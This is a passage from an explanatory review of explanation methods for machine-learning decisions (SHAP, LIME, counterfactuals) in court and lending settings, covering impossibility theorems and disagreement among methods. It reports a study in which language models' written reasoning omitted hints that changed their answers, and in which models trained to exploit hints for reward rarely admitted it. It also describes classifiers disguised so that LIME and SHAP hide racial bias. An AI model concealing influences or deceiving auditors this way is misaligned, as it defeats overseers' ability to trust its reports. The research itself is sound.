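In the invented model the features are independent, so the proof applies. Its PDP curves add up to 0.1 + 0.2*a* + 0.2*b* + 0.2*c*, the same surrogate as in the table. No other sum of separate effects can have an R-squared above 0.75, because the remaining quarter of the variance comes from the interaction between a missed date and being under 25. A low score on this test can therefore mean either that the explanation is bad or that the model contains interactions that no explanation of this kind can express.

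The test also does not measure whether a person would understand the explanation. An explanation that spreads small effects over forty features could score well and still be useless to a defendant.

### Measures that prefer damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer then tested the quality measures themselves. They took an explanation and damaged it, either by adding noise to its curves or by shuffling the values along each curve, which assigns the effects to the wrong feature values. The original should always be better. They counted how often each measure ranked it higher:

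| Measure | Correct on average | Correct on shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R-squared | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 32.4% | 28.3% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Faithfulness correlation, which did best, is a deletion test that replaces random groups of features with their averages. Infidelity, which makes small random changes to the case, usually gave the shuffled explanation a better score than the real one. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects, which mostly determine the infidelity score.

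The damaged version scored better on sparseness and complexity about two-thirds of the time. Explanations score better on both measures when they concentrate on a few features, and noise tends to make a few features stand out. A company that chose its explanations by these measures could send its customers reasons that are short and clear but false.

Max-sensitivity, which measures stability, was good at detecting damaged explanations but was little help in choosing between working ones. Selbæk and Hammer compared the four undamaged methods on the same model and found almost no correlation (0.035) between the max-sensitivity ranking and their measure of fidelity.

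Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their test may favour measures that work from the same curves they damaged. Damaging individual SHAP values instead might produce a different ranking of the measures. But a measure that scores a shuffled explanation above the original is harder to excuse.

Even reasonable measures can disagree. LIME came last in this study but slightly ahead of SHAP on both datasets in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces such differences to three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one, and how to combine the results. A regulator that required "90% fidelity" without specifying all three would let a company pick a measure by which its explanations pass.

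### Explaining a model that people can already read

Another way to test LIME and SHAP is to apply them to an interpretable model, where the right answer is known. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test as part of an audit of models that identify people who have had a heart attack, using data from a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. The interpretable model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a readable curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its own terms show how important each feature is overall.

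They compared this true ranking with the rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. LIME reached only about 0.63 however many samples it used, so it put roughly four in five pairs in the right order. About six of its top ten features belonged in the true top ten. Kernel SHAP improved from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500, at which point it put about 93% of pairs in the right order.

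More samples reduced Kernel SHAP's error, so some of that error was sampling noise. LIME's error seems to come from the method or its settings. Some of the remaining difference between SHAP and the interpretable model might not be error, because SHAP divides the effect of each feature pair between the two features, while the interpretable model lists it as a separate term.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also applied TreeSHAP to boosted trees trained on the same data, and the agreement between its ranking and the interpretable model's levelled off at 0.88. That figure is harder to interpret because the two models may actually differ in how much they rely on each feature. All these rankings describe the whole model. The audit did not test explanations of predictions for individual respondents, where errors cannot average out over many people.

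## What a single explanation can prove about a complex model

Even if a program computes Sam's SHAP values exactly, they don't settle whether the model would still have flagged Sam without the missed court date. A second invented model has different scores but produces the same SHAP values for Sam:

| Missed court date | Under 25 | Pending charge | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
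| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2, no flag | 0, no flag |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4, no flag | 0, no flag |
| **0** | **1** | **0** | **0.2, no flag** | **0.55, flag** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4, no flag | 0.05, no flag |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2, no flag | 0.35, no flag |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4, no flag | 0.65, flag |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6, flag (Sam) | 0.6, flag (Sam) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8, flag | 1.0, flag |

Both models have an average score of 0.4. In both, SHAP gives Sam +0.15 for the missed date, +0.15 for age and −0.10 for the lack of a pending charge. But if Sam's lawyer got the missed date removed from the record, the first model would no longer flag Sam, while the second still would.

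Günther and colleagues point out that SHAP values amount to one equation per feature. The unknowns are the model's average scores when different sets of features are held fixed. Because Sam has three equations for seven unknowns, many different models fit them. A model with 34 features would have 34 equations for more than 17 billion unknowns.

### When an explanation is informative

To define what someone can conclude from an explanation, Günther and colleagues start with a class of models. This contains every model that the person considers possible, given what they know about how the developer built it. Two smaller sets matter:

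- The models that fit the prediction are those in the class that give this person the output they actually got.
- The models that fit the explanation are those in the first set that would also produce the same explanation for this person.

An explanation is informative if there is some chance of randomly drawing a group of other people for whom it rules out a combination of predictions. It rules out a combination if a model that fits the prediction being explained could give it, but no model that fits the explanation could. The explanation is uninformative if every combination remains possible for any group of any size, except in draws with probability zero.

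An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be uninformative. For example, "your score was 0.6" is true of Sam's model but adds nothing to the prediction.

An explanation can rule out some models without narrowing down what the actual model predicts for other people. A decision tree's score is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero for almost everyone. A zero gradient shows that the tree has no cut-off exactly at this person's income, which excludes some trees. But a tree with a cut-off one penny away could make the same predictions as an excluded tree for everyone else in the sample.

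Sam's SHAP values are informative by this definition because there are only eight kinds of defendant. They imply that the average score is 0.4, which rules out a model that gives 0 to all seven other kinds. That doesn't help Sam's lawyer, who wants to know what the score would be without the missed date. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient.

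### A straight line and a slightly wavy one

Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, where *x* is income in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.2 + 0.01*x*

An applicant who earns £30,000 scores 0.5, and the gradient there is 0.01 per £1,000. If the applicant knows that the model is a straight line, the score and gradient determine the whole line. For example, the score at £45,000 must be 0.65.

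Now add a tiny ripple that repeats about every £314:

score = 0.2 + 0.01*x* − 0.001 sin(20(*x* − 30))

The new score is never more than 0.001 away from the line, and the applicant still gets 0.5. But the gradient at £30,000 is now 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. Someone who relied on this gradient would expect a score of 0.35 at £45,000, but the model would give about 0.65. A faster ripple could produce any gradient.

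Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for straight lines but completely uninformative for the class of smooth curves that stay close to a line, however close they have to stay. The proof works by patching one model into another:

1. Take any other model in the class that gives the applicant a score of 0.5, and any finite list of other incomes.
2. With probability 1, none of those incomes is exactly £30,000, so there is a small gap around £30,000 that contains none of them.
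3. In the middle of the gap, replace the other model with the lender's real one. Leave it alone outside the gap, and join the two parts smoothly.
4. The patched model has the right score and the right gradient at £30,000, but it makes the other model's predictions for every income on the list.

If the gap is small enough, the patched model also stays close to a line. The applicant therefore can't use the gradient to rule out any of the other model's predictions.

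A limit on how fast the slope can change prevents this. The slope at £30,000 then has to stay roughly right for somewhat higher and lower incomes, so it restricts the predictions there. Limiting only the steepness of the curve is not enough, because the slope of the rippled score always stays between −0.01 and 0.03, which is not steep, yet it goes from one extreme to the other within £157.

### The conditions for each method

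Günther and colleagues prove similar results for the other main methods. In the table, a tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any path through it.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable models, even with a limit on steepness | The slope can change only at a limited rate |
| Interventional SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth, and additive models built from them | The tree has limited depth |
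| Anchor | Trees of unlimited depth, if the precision is below 1 | The tree has limited depth, or the precision is exactly 1 |
| Counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth, continuous models and differentiable models, unless it is the nearest one | The tree has limited depth, or the score can change only at a limited rate and the person also learns the counterfactual's score, or the counterfactual is certain to be the nearest one |

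For SHAP, the proof uses the fact that a person's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on cases that share at least one exact feature value with that person. If the features are continuous, a random sample contains no such cases. A deep enough tree can put each person in the sample in a tiny region with any score, then adjust scores elsewhere to restore the average.

The result for additive models is more surprising, because SHAP recovers their terms exactly, though only at the person's own values. If the curve for income can jump anywhere, someone who learns that an income of £30,000 adds 0.1 to the score knows nothing about the effect of £31,000.

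A tree with depth *K* has at most 2^*K* compartments, so it can't fit everyone separately once the sample is large enough. The total of the SHAP values then gives information about the predictions, because it reveals the average score. In practice this may not be much information, because the proof needs a sample large enough to use up every compartment. That takes 8 people for a depth of 3 but more than a million for a depth of 20. Boosted trees may need an even larger sample, since combining 400 trees of depth 6 into a single tree could take a depth of up to 2,400.

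SHAP can also fail on simple models if features are correlated. In an example where two features are always equal, interventional SHAP is uninformative even for models that give one score to each square of a coarse grid. The SHAP values depend on the model's scores for cases where the two features differ. Those cases never occur, so the SHAP values don't restrict the predictions for real people.

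If an anchor has perfect precision, the model flags everyone who satisfies the rule, so the reader knows the decision for the whole group. With a precision of 0.95, the exceptions could include anyone in that group except the person who received the explanation. The sufficient reasons that Marques-Silva and Huang define have no exceptions, but a program that finds anchors only by sampling cases cannot prove that its rules have none.

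The nearest counterfactual is informative for a similar reason. If the smallest change that would reverse a person's decision has a certain size, everyone who differs from that person by less gets the same decision. However, Günther and colleagues note that practical programs search for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. Searching along one feature at a time doesn't provide that guarantee, even if the program finds the nearest reversal in each direction, because it never checks changes to several features at once.

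The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, except that two imperfect anchors may overlap in a way that guarantees the decision for a smaller group.

### Guessing from an attribution

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) ask whether someone can use an attribution to answer particular questions about a model. One such question, about recourse, is whether a higher income would raise the applicant's score. Another is whether the model relies on a spurious feature, one that should have no bearing on the result.

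Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness and linearity correspond to two of Shapley's conditions, the one about the total and the one about sums of models.

A rich enough class of models, such as neural networks, easily contains two models with the same attribution but opposite answers to the question. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell the two apart. If they answer "yes" 70% of the time when they see that attribution, they are right 70% of the time about one model and 30% of the time about the other. The two rates always add up to 100%, just as they would if the person ignored the attribution and guessed.

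The two models at the start of this section show the same problem on a small scale. Their SHAP values are identical, but without the missed date, Sam would have avoided the flag under only one of them.

The proof about gradients relies on changing the model very close to the person, because a gradient depends only on scores there. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the person with a population or a baseline, which may be far away. In this proof, Bilodeau and colleagues therefore keep the model's behaviour near the person and change it elsewhere until the attributions match.

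The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks, where simpler methods sometimes did better at these tasks. Completeness and linearity may be attractive properties for dividing up a score, but they don't make the result a good guide to what would change the score.

Running the model repeatedly on altered versions of the case works better. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can answer the questions reliably if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Sam's question about the missed date would need only one run because the feature has just two values, but Sam cannot run the model.

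### How far the theorems apply to real decisions

Günther and colleagues' definition is very strict because it counts only what follows with certainty. Suppose an anchor has a precision of 0.95, and someone picks 100 people at random from those who satisfy it. The chance that the model flags none of them is 0.05 to the power of 100, which is practically zero. Because that outcome is still possible, the anchor counts as uninformative for deep trees. A judge would reasonably say that the anchor gave some information about those 100 people. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability for future work.

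The definition also tests explanations on random people, while a decision subject may care about one particular altered case. An applicant who learns that the lender would have approved them with an income of £45,000 knows something definite about the model. Under the definition, this fact is uninformative for complex models because a random sample will almost never include someone identical to the applicant except for an income of exactly £45,000. But if the applicant's true income was £45,000 and the lender had recorded £30,000 by mistake, this fact would be all the applicant needed.

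The counterfactual is less useful as advice, because the applicant might get a raise to £45,200, and a complex model could reject that income even though it would accept £45,000. Günther and colleagues illustrate this risk with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, whose decision changes back very close to the counterfactual. They argue that people generally use explanations to draw conclusions about other cases, and that these conclusions are unreliable if people know nothing about the model's complexity.

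Real models may also be much less erratic than their class allows. No finite number of SHAP explanations is informative for trees of unlimited depth, but in Selbæk and Hammer's tests on real datasets, curves made from averaged SHAP values explained about 80% of the variance in the scores of complex models. A developer who fits a model to noisy data usually has reasons to avoid large changes in its output between similar people. But Sam's explanation looks the same whether or not the model is erratic.

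The negative theorems also assume continuous features, but many entries in court records are yes/no. A yes/no feature can't vary by a tiny amount, so there is no small gap in which to patch a model, and people in a random sample often share values with Sam. SHAP values then restrict the possible predictions, but they may not answer the important question, as the second invented model shows.

Explanations can still help find faults. Günther and colleagues accept uses like this, where the explanation suggests what to check and a mistaken suggestion does little harm. They are concerned with high-stakes decisions, where the recipient may have only the explanation. The problem arises even if the organisation is honest and calculates everything correctly, and better wording cannot supply the missing information.

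### What a guarantee for a court tool could look like

A court can learn more from an explanation if the developer also publishes a proven limit on the model's complexity. The type of limit depends on the features and the model.

If a tool uses numerical features and its score changes smoothly, the developer could limit how fast the slope changes to at most *β*. When one feature changes by *h*, the new score then differs from the score predicted by the gradient by at most *βh*²/2.

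For example, a smooth tool might flag scores of 0.45 or more and use the number of years since the person last missed a court date as an input. A defendant scores 0.52, the gradient is −0.04 per year, and the developer has proved that *β* is at most 0.01. What would the tool have done if the missed date were further in the past and the rest of the record were the same?

| Extra years | Score predicted by the gradient | Largest possible error | Possible scores | Decision |
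|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 0.475 to 0.485 | flag |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.42 to 0.46 | uncertain |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.045 | 0.355 to 0.445 | no flag |

The defendant's lawyer could only guess at all three decisions from the gradient alone, but with the limit can be certain of two and knows that the third needs another run of the model. Günther and colleagues show that the limit only has to hold within a stated distance of the person, not across the whole model.

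A limit on how fast the score can change would make counterfactuals more useful. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.6 or more and guarantees that a £1,000 change in income never moves the score by more than 0.02. If the explanation includes the score of 0.65 at £45,000, the applicant can work out that income would have to change by at least £2,500 for the score to fall to 0.6. The lender would therefore also approve any income from £42,500 to £47,500 if the other features stayed the same.

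The first invented model could not offer such a guarantee for exact age, because Sam's score drops by 0.4 on Sam's 25th birthday. A limit on depth suits models with sudden jumps better. The first model's flag needs a tree with only two questions, one about the missed date and one about age. In any single tree, the answers on a person's path determine the output, so a depth of four means every decision has a reason with at most four conditions. But a tree that shallow is already an interpretable model, and the court could publish it. For large collections of trees, the total depth is usually too great for a limit to guarantee much.

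If all the features are yes/no, the developer can guarantee that a counterfactual is a nearest one by checking every smaller change. With 34 features, there are 34 ways to change one and 561 ways to change two. If none of these 595 changes removes the flag, the court knows that at least three entries in the record would have to be different. If changing a single feature removes it, no smaller change exists, and the defendant can ask for the full list of single changes that would have worked.

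Any such guarantee has to state the numerical limit, its units, the range of cases it covers and the version of the model. A developer who refits the model would have to prove the guarantee again. With a tabular foundation model, the proof would also have to cover the table of past cases, because changing that table can change the scores. The limit also has to be tight enough to be useful. If it were 0.3 per year of age, a defendant whose score was 0.1 above the threshold would know only that being up to four months older or younger would not have changed the flag.

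## Explanations that conflict and explanations that are manipulated

A developer who has proved a limit on a model's complexity still has to choose which explanation to send, and several can be correct. SHAP explains Sam's score by comparing Sam with a reference population, which so far has been all defendants. If the reference population contains only people who have missed a court date, Sam's age becomes the main factor, contributing +0.20, while the missed date contributes 0 and the lack of a pending charge contributes −0.10.

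| Sam compared with | Average score | Missed court date | Under 25 | No pending charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 0.4 | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| People who have missed a court date | 0.5 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| People under 25 | 0.5 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.10 |
| A person of 25 or over with a clean record and no charge | 0.2 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |

The model and Sam's score are the same in every row, and all the numbers are exact. The numbers differ because each row compares Sam with a different group. A missed date can't explain why Sam scored higher than other people who have missed one. A prosecutor who wanted to stress Sam's conduct would choose the comparison with people under 25, while a defence lawyer who wanted to argue that the tool penalises youth would choose the comparison with people who have missed a date.

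The last row uses a single reference case, with every feature set to zero. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. The choice matters much less when the options are similar. *RelShap* (2026) reports a negligible difference between using a model's training data and the full dataset for SHAP, as long as both have the same distribution.

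Günther and colleagues attribute conflicting explanations to using such a limited tool on arbitrarily complex models. Complexity can't be the whole cause, since Sam's model has only three features. Even on a points scorecard, the two benchmarks in the commentary on Regulation B produced different main reasons for refusing the same applicant. But anyone who has the scorecard can look up the points, while an applicant refused by a complex model may have only the list of reasons.

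### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. All but one said the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They cared more about whether the explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

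Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them give the share of top features that meet a condition:

- Feature agreement: both explanations include the feature.
- Rank agreement: both put it in the same position.
- Sign agreement: both give it the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement: both give it the same position and sign.

The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features.

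The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. In one test, a neural network predicted defendants' COMPAS risk categories from seven features. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain this, because SHAP used all 128 subsets of the features and the other methods took enough samples for their results to settle.

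Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features. It was severe for a network that sorted news articles by topic. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well on which regions of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Some of these differences are not real conflicts. For Sam, LIME assigns +0.2 to having a pending charge, while SHAP assigns −0.10 to not having one. Sign agreement is therefore only two out of three, although both figures are right. Before an analyst concludes that two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, and that both use the same baseline and the same way of leaving features out. They also recommend measuring each method's sampling error.

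These checks help an analyst, but a defendant who receives a list of factors usually can't tell which question it answers. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the methods measure different things, and say this is exactly their point.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners to compare pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of their answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recent it was, and about another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition could lead someone to reject a correct explanation that reveals an unexpected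 reliance on race.

Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Half of them resolved these with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and 36% had no way to resolve them. The remaining 14% suggested using a measure such as fidelity, but fidelity measures can also conflict.

### Running the same method again

A single method can also give different explanations for the same decision. To save time, SHAP programs often use a sample of about 100 people instead of the whole reference population. Suppose that 48 people in Sam's sample have missed a court date, 53 are under 25, and 25 are in both groups. The missed date then gets 0.16 and age gets 0.14. If the counts of 48 and 53 were swapped, age would come first. The two features tie in the full population, so two random samples would give Sam different main factors about 45%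 of the time.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on real data by running SHAP five times on the same model and case, each time with a new sample of 100 people. For a neural network that assessed borrowers from a dataset of 45,000 people, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. Results were steadier on two smaller datasets, where the usual leading feature came first in about 96 to 97% of runs. Even there, one refused applicant got two lists of three main factors with no factor in common, although the model was highly confident in the refusal.

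The contributions changed little between runs. The rankings probably differed because several features had contributions of nearly the same size, so a small change could reorder them. A lender's engineers could look at the numbers and think the explanations were stable, even though its customers received different reasons.

Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random sample with a small set of typical cases. The runs then agreed much more closely with one another, but their results were often further from those based on all the training data.

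An explanation can also depend on how the developer records a feature. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) took a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 and, without changing the model, replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. Across six sets of bands, the predicted category changed for at most 5.8% of people. But the contribution SHAP assigned to age typically changed by 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did when Patel reran SHAP on the original ages.

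Only two of the six sets of bands changed LIME's coefficient for age by more than it normally varies between runs. But LIME is less consistent than SHAP from run to run, so Patel's comparison doesn't show that LIME is more reliable. With both methods, the top three features typically stayed the same, so a person who wanted a short list would have noticed nothing in this test. Someone who wanted to know how much age mattered could have got quite different answers.

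Explanations can also change when the case changes slightly. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored how robust explanations of neural networks were on bank and home-loan data. LIME and SHAP both averaged below 0.5, which the paper treats as highly unstable.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that instability is unavoidable when a simple model stands in for a complex one. Leonelli considers an explanation that varies arbitrarily across similar cases worse than none, because it gives a false impression of transparency. But not all variation is arbitrary. Sam's explanation should change when Sam turns 25, but not because the program drew a different 100 people.

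### Models that hide what they use

Somebody can also build a model so that its explanations mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, started with classifiers that used only race or gender. The one for ProPublica's COMPAS data rated every black defendant high risk and nobody else. They then disguised these classifiers so that LIME and SHAP would report harmless factors instead. The table shows how often each method stopped ranking race or gender first:

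| Data | What the original model used | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in 1,994 American communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

This is possible because both methods run the model on artificial records, many of which don't resemble any real person. The model's outputs for these records affect the explanation but not any defendant. Someone who controls the model can therefore make it give unbiased outputs for artificial records while it discriminates against real people.

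SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. The models disguised against LIME made the same decisions as the original biased models in every real test case, while those disguised against SHAP did so in only 75 to 91% of cases. A disguise that used two harmless features instead of one removed race from first place in SHAP's ranking only about 70% of the time. Later work such as *SHLIME* (2025) tries to defend both methods against such manipulation.

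An investigator could detect these particular models without LIME or SHAP. Comparing the decisions for real defendants would show that the COMPAS model rated nearly all black defendants high risk and hardly anyone else.

### Choosing the explanation that suits the explainer

Bordt and colleagues argue that a company can get the explanation it wants without disguising its model. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone has the same goal, from adversarial ones. A developer looking for faults in a model wants the most revealing explanation. A lender answering an applicant who may sue produces the explanation itself and has no reason to reveal anything that would help the applicant's case.

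The lender has four main choices:

- the explanation method
- its settings, such as the width in LIME
- the model, since equally accurate models can have different explanations, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also found
- the reference population

Each choice may be defensible, so a judge or regulator has little basis for objecting to the lender's. Counterfactuals give the lender just as much freedom. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each applicant in the German credit data, so a lender that has to give only one can leave out any that would be embarrassing.

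Their argument assumes that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. The table of Sam's contributions supports this, since nothing in the model determines which row is the real explanation. But some narrower questions, such as whether the model would have flagged Sam without the missed court date, have a single right answer. A law that requires companies to answer such a question leaves them much less freedom than one that only requires them to explain the decision.

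### How many cases an auditor needs

A group of applicants could pool their decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases this would take without access to the model. They treat an explanation as a region around the person and a simple rule that should predict the model's decisions there. For Sam's anchor, the region is everyone under 25 who has missed a court date, and the rule is that the model flags them. To estimate how often the rule is wrong, an auditor needs to see decisions about other people in the region.

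Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/*λ*, where *λ* is the share of the population in the smallest region. With far fewer cases, any auditor will misjudge some models and explanations at least a third of the time. With enough cases, an auditor can succeed by splitting them in two and using one half to check the explanations in the other.

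Sam's region contains a quarter of all defendants, so 800 cases would include about 200 people we could use to check the rule. If a region contained one person in 10,000, it would take about two million cases to find 200.

Regions can be much smaller still. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an artificial example with *d* features where each explanation must be a linear rule for a ball-shaped region. For some people, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the region, or the region contains at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With ten features, that limit is about one person in 20,000. With 34, as in HART, it is less than one in five quadrillion.

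Real data may be easier to audit than this example, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect anchors to be auditable for tables with few features. Their framework does not cover SHAP, because it is unclear what region or rule a list of contributions would correspond to. They also warn that explanations can pass an audit and still mislead people in other ways.

### Limiting the choice

A court or regulator could fix the method, its settings and the reference population in advance, so that a company can't choose whatever suits it in each case. Somebody still has to choose the population. All defendants would be a sensible default for Sam, because the tool scores all of them, and comparing Sam only with those who have missed a court date would hide the effect of missing one. Fixing the random sample as well would make the explanation repeatable, but Sam's main factor would still depend on which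 defendants were in it, though less so with a larger sample.

Companies could also report several explanations. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP repeatedly and reporting how much the results vary. Sam would then learn that the missed date and age were about equally important. One of their test runs took about 24 hours for 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds per person, so five runs for one defendant would take less than a minute. The court could also give Sam the contributions for several reference populations. But repeated runs would not expose a disguised model if they all showed the same harmless factor.

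*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would reduce confusion, but agreement doesn't show that an explanation is right. For example, LIME and SHAP can both attribute a decision to a harmless factor when the model used race.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Bordt and colleagues add that auditors who can run the model on cases of their choice should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example for discrimination. Access to the code and training data would allow more thorough tests, but those tests could take considerable staff and money. Even then, auditors could not establish which of several plausible explanations was correct.

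Access to a model also helps only if the auditor runs the right tests. Slack and colleagues assumed that regulators could run the disguised models, but regulators who relied on LIME would still have missed the bias.

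## Language models that write reasons for their own decisions

LIME and SHAP are separate programs that someone has to run on a model. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can read a case file, decide the case and write its own reasons. Those reasons may read like a judge's or a loan officer's, but they are another output of the model, and someone still has to test whether they match how the model reached the decision.

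### Highlighted words in a text classifier

Simpler text classifiers output only a category, so an analyst explains their decisions with the methods already described, treating each word or part of a word as a feature. The result is usually a copy of the document with the most important words highlighted.

In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested such highlights on LegalBERT, a neural network for legal text. They trained it on 9,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict which articles of the human rights convention each applicant accused a state of violating. They then masked all but the words that SHAP ranked highest and measured how much the predicted probability changed, where a smaller change means better highlights.

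They also tried to make the model fairer. Because stereotypes often concern a group's warmth or competence, they added a training goal that pushed apart the model's internal representations of opposite words for these traits. The gap between groups in how often the model predicted a violation hardly changed, going from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity. But the highlights got worse in all five training runs. With the top 10% of words kept, the average shift in probability rose from 0.128 to 0.180. Pairing the same words at random had a similar effect, so the decline did not depend on matching the pairs to stereotypes.

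An auditor who compared only the highlights would have seen a clear change and could have mistaken it for a change in fairness. To check whether the model had become fairer, the auditor would have had to compare its decisions across groups.

Highlights also can't show that part of a document was left out of the model's input. LegalBERT accepts at most 512 words or parts of words, and about 80% of the training documents were longer, so El Kacemi and colleagues gave it only the beginning and end of those documents. If an applicant's strongest fact was in the middle, it would not be highlighted, and the applicant might wrongly conclude that the model had received it and given it no weight.

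### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and computes each one from all the text so far. If it gives its decision first, the reasons that follow can't have influenced that decision. The model produces them from the case file and the decision, and another model given the same text could do this equally well.

A model can write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length. The model then computes its answer from both the case file and the written reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the decision. However, a fact in the case file can also affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

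One test is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues developed this test in 2023 and counted reasoning as post-hoc if the answer stayed the same, according to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024). By their measure, faithfulness increased with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then decreased. But an unchanged answer is ambiguous, because a capable model may have corrected the mistake. A changed answer shows that the reasoning had some effect, but the reasoning may still omit other things that influenced the answer.

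*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two faults in written reasons. An incomplete reason omits a factor that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites a factor that didn't. Suppose a model prefers a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man for a nursing job and cites her problem-solving skills. The reason is incomplete if her sex also influenced the choice, and unsound if her skills had no influence.

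### Planting a hint

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known demonstration that language models can leave out influences on their answers when they write their reasoning. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer that an authority supposedly favoured. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning.

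Young used a later version of the test, which has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is B.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, had tested two reasoning models with the same six types of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning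 mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young thinks the difference probably comes from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

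The definition matters a great deal. Young judged the same reasoning in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale phrases and passed only unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
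| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
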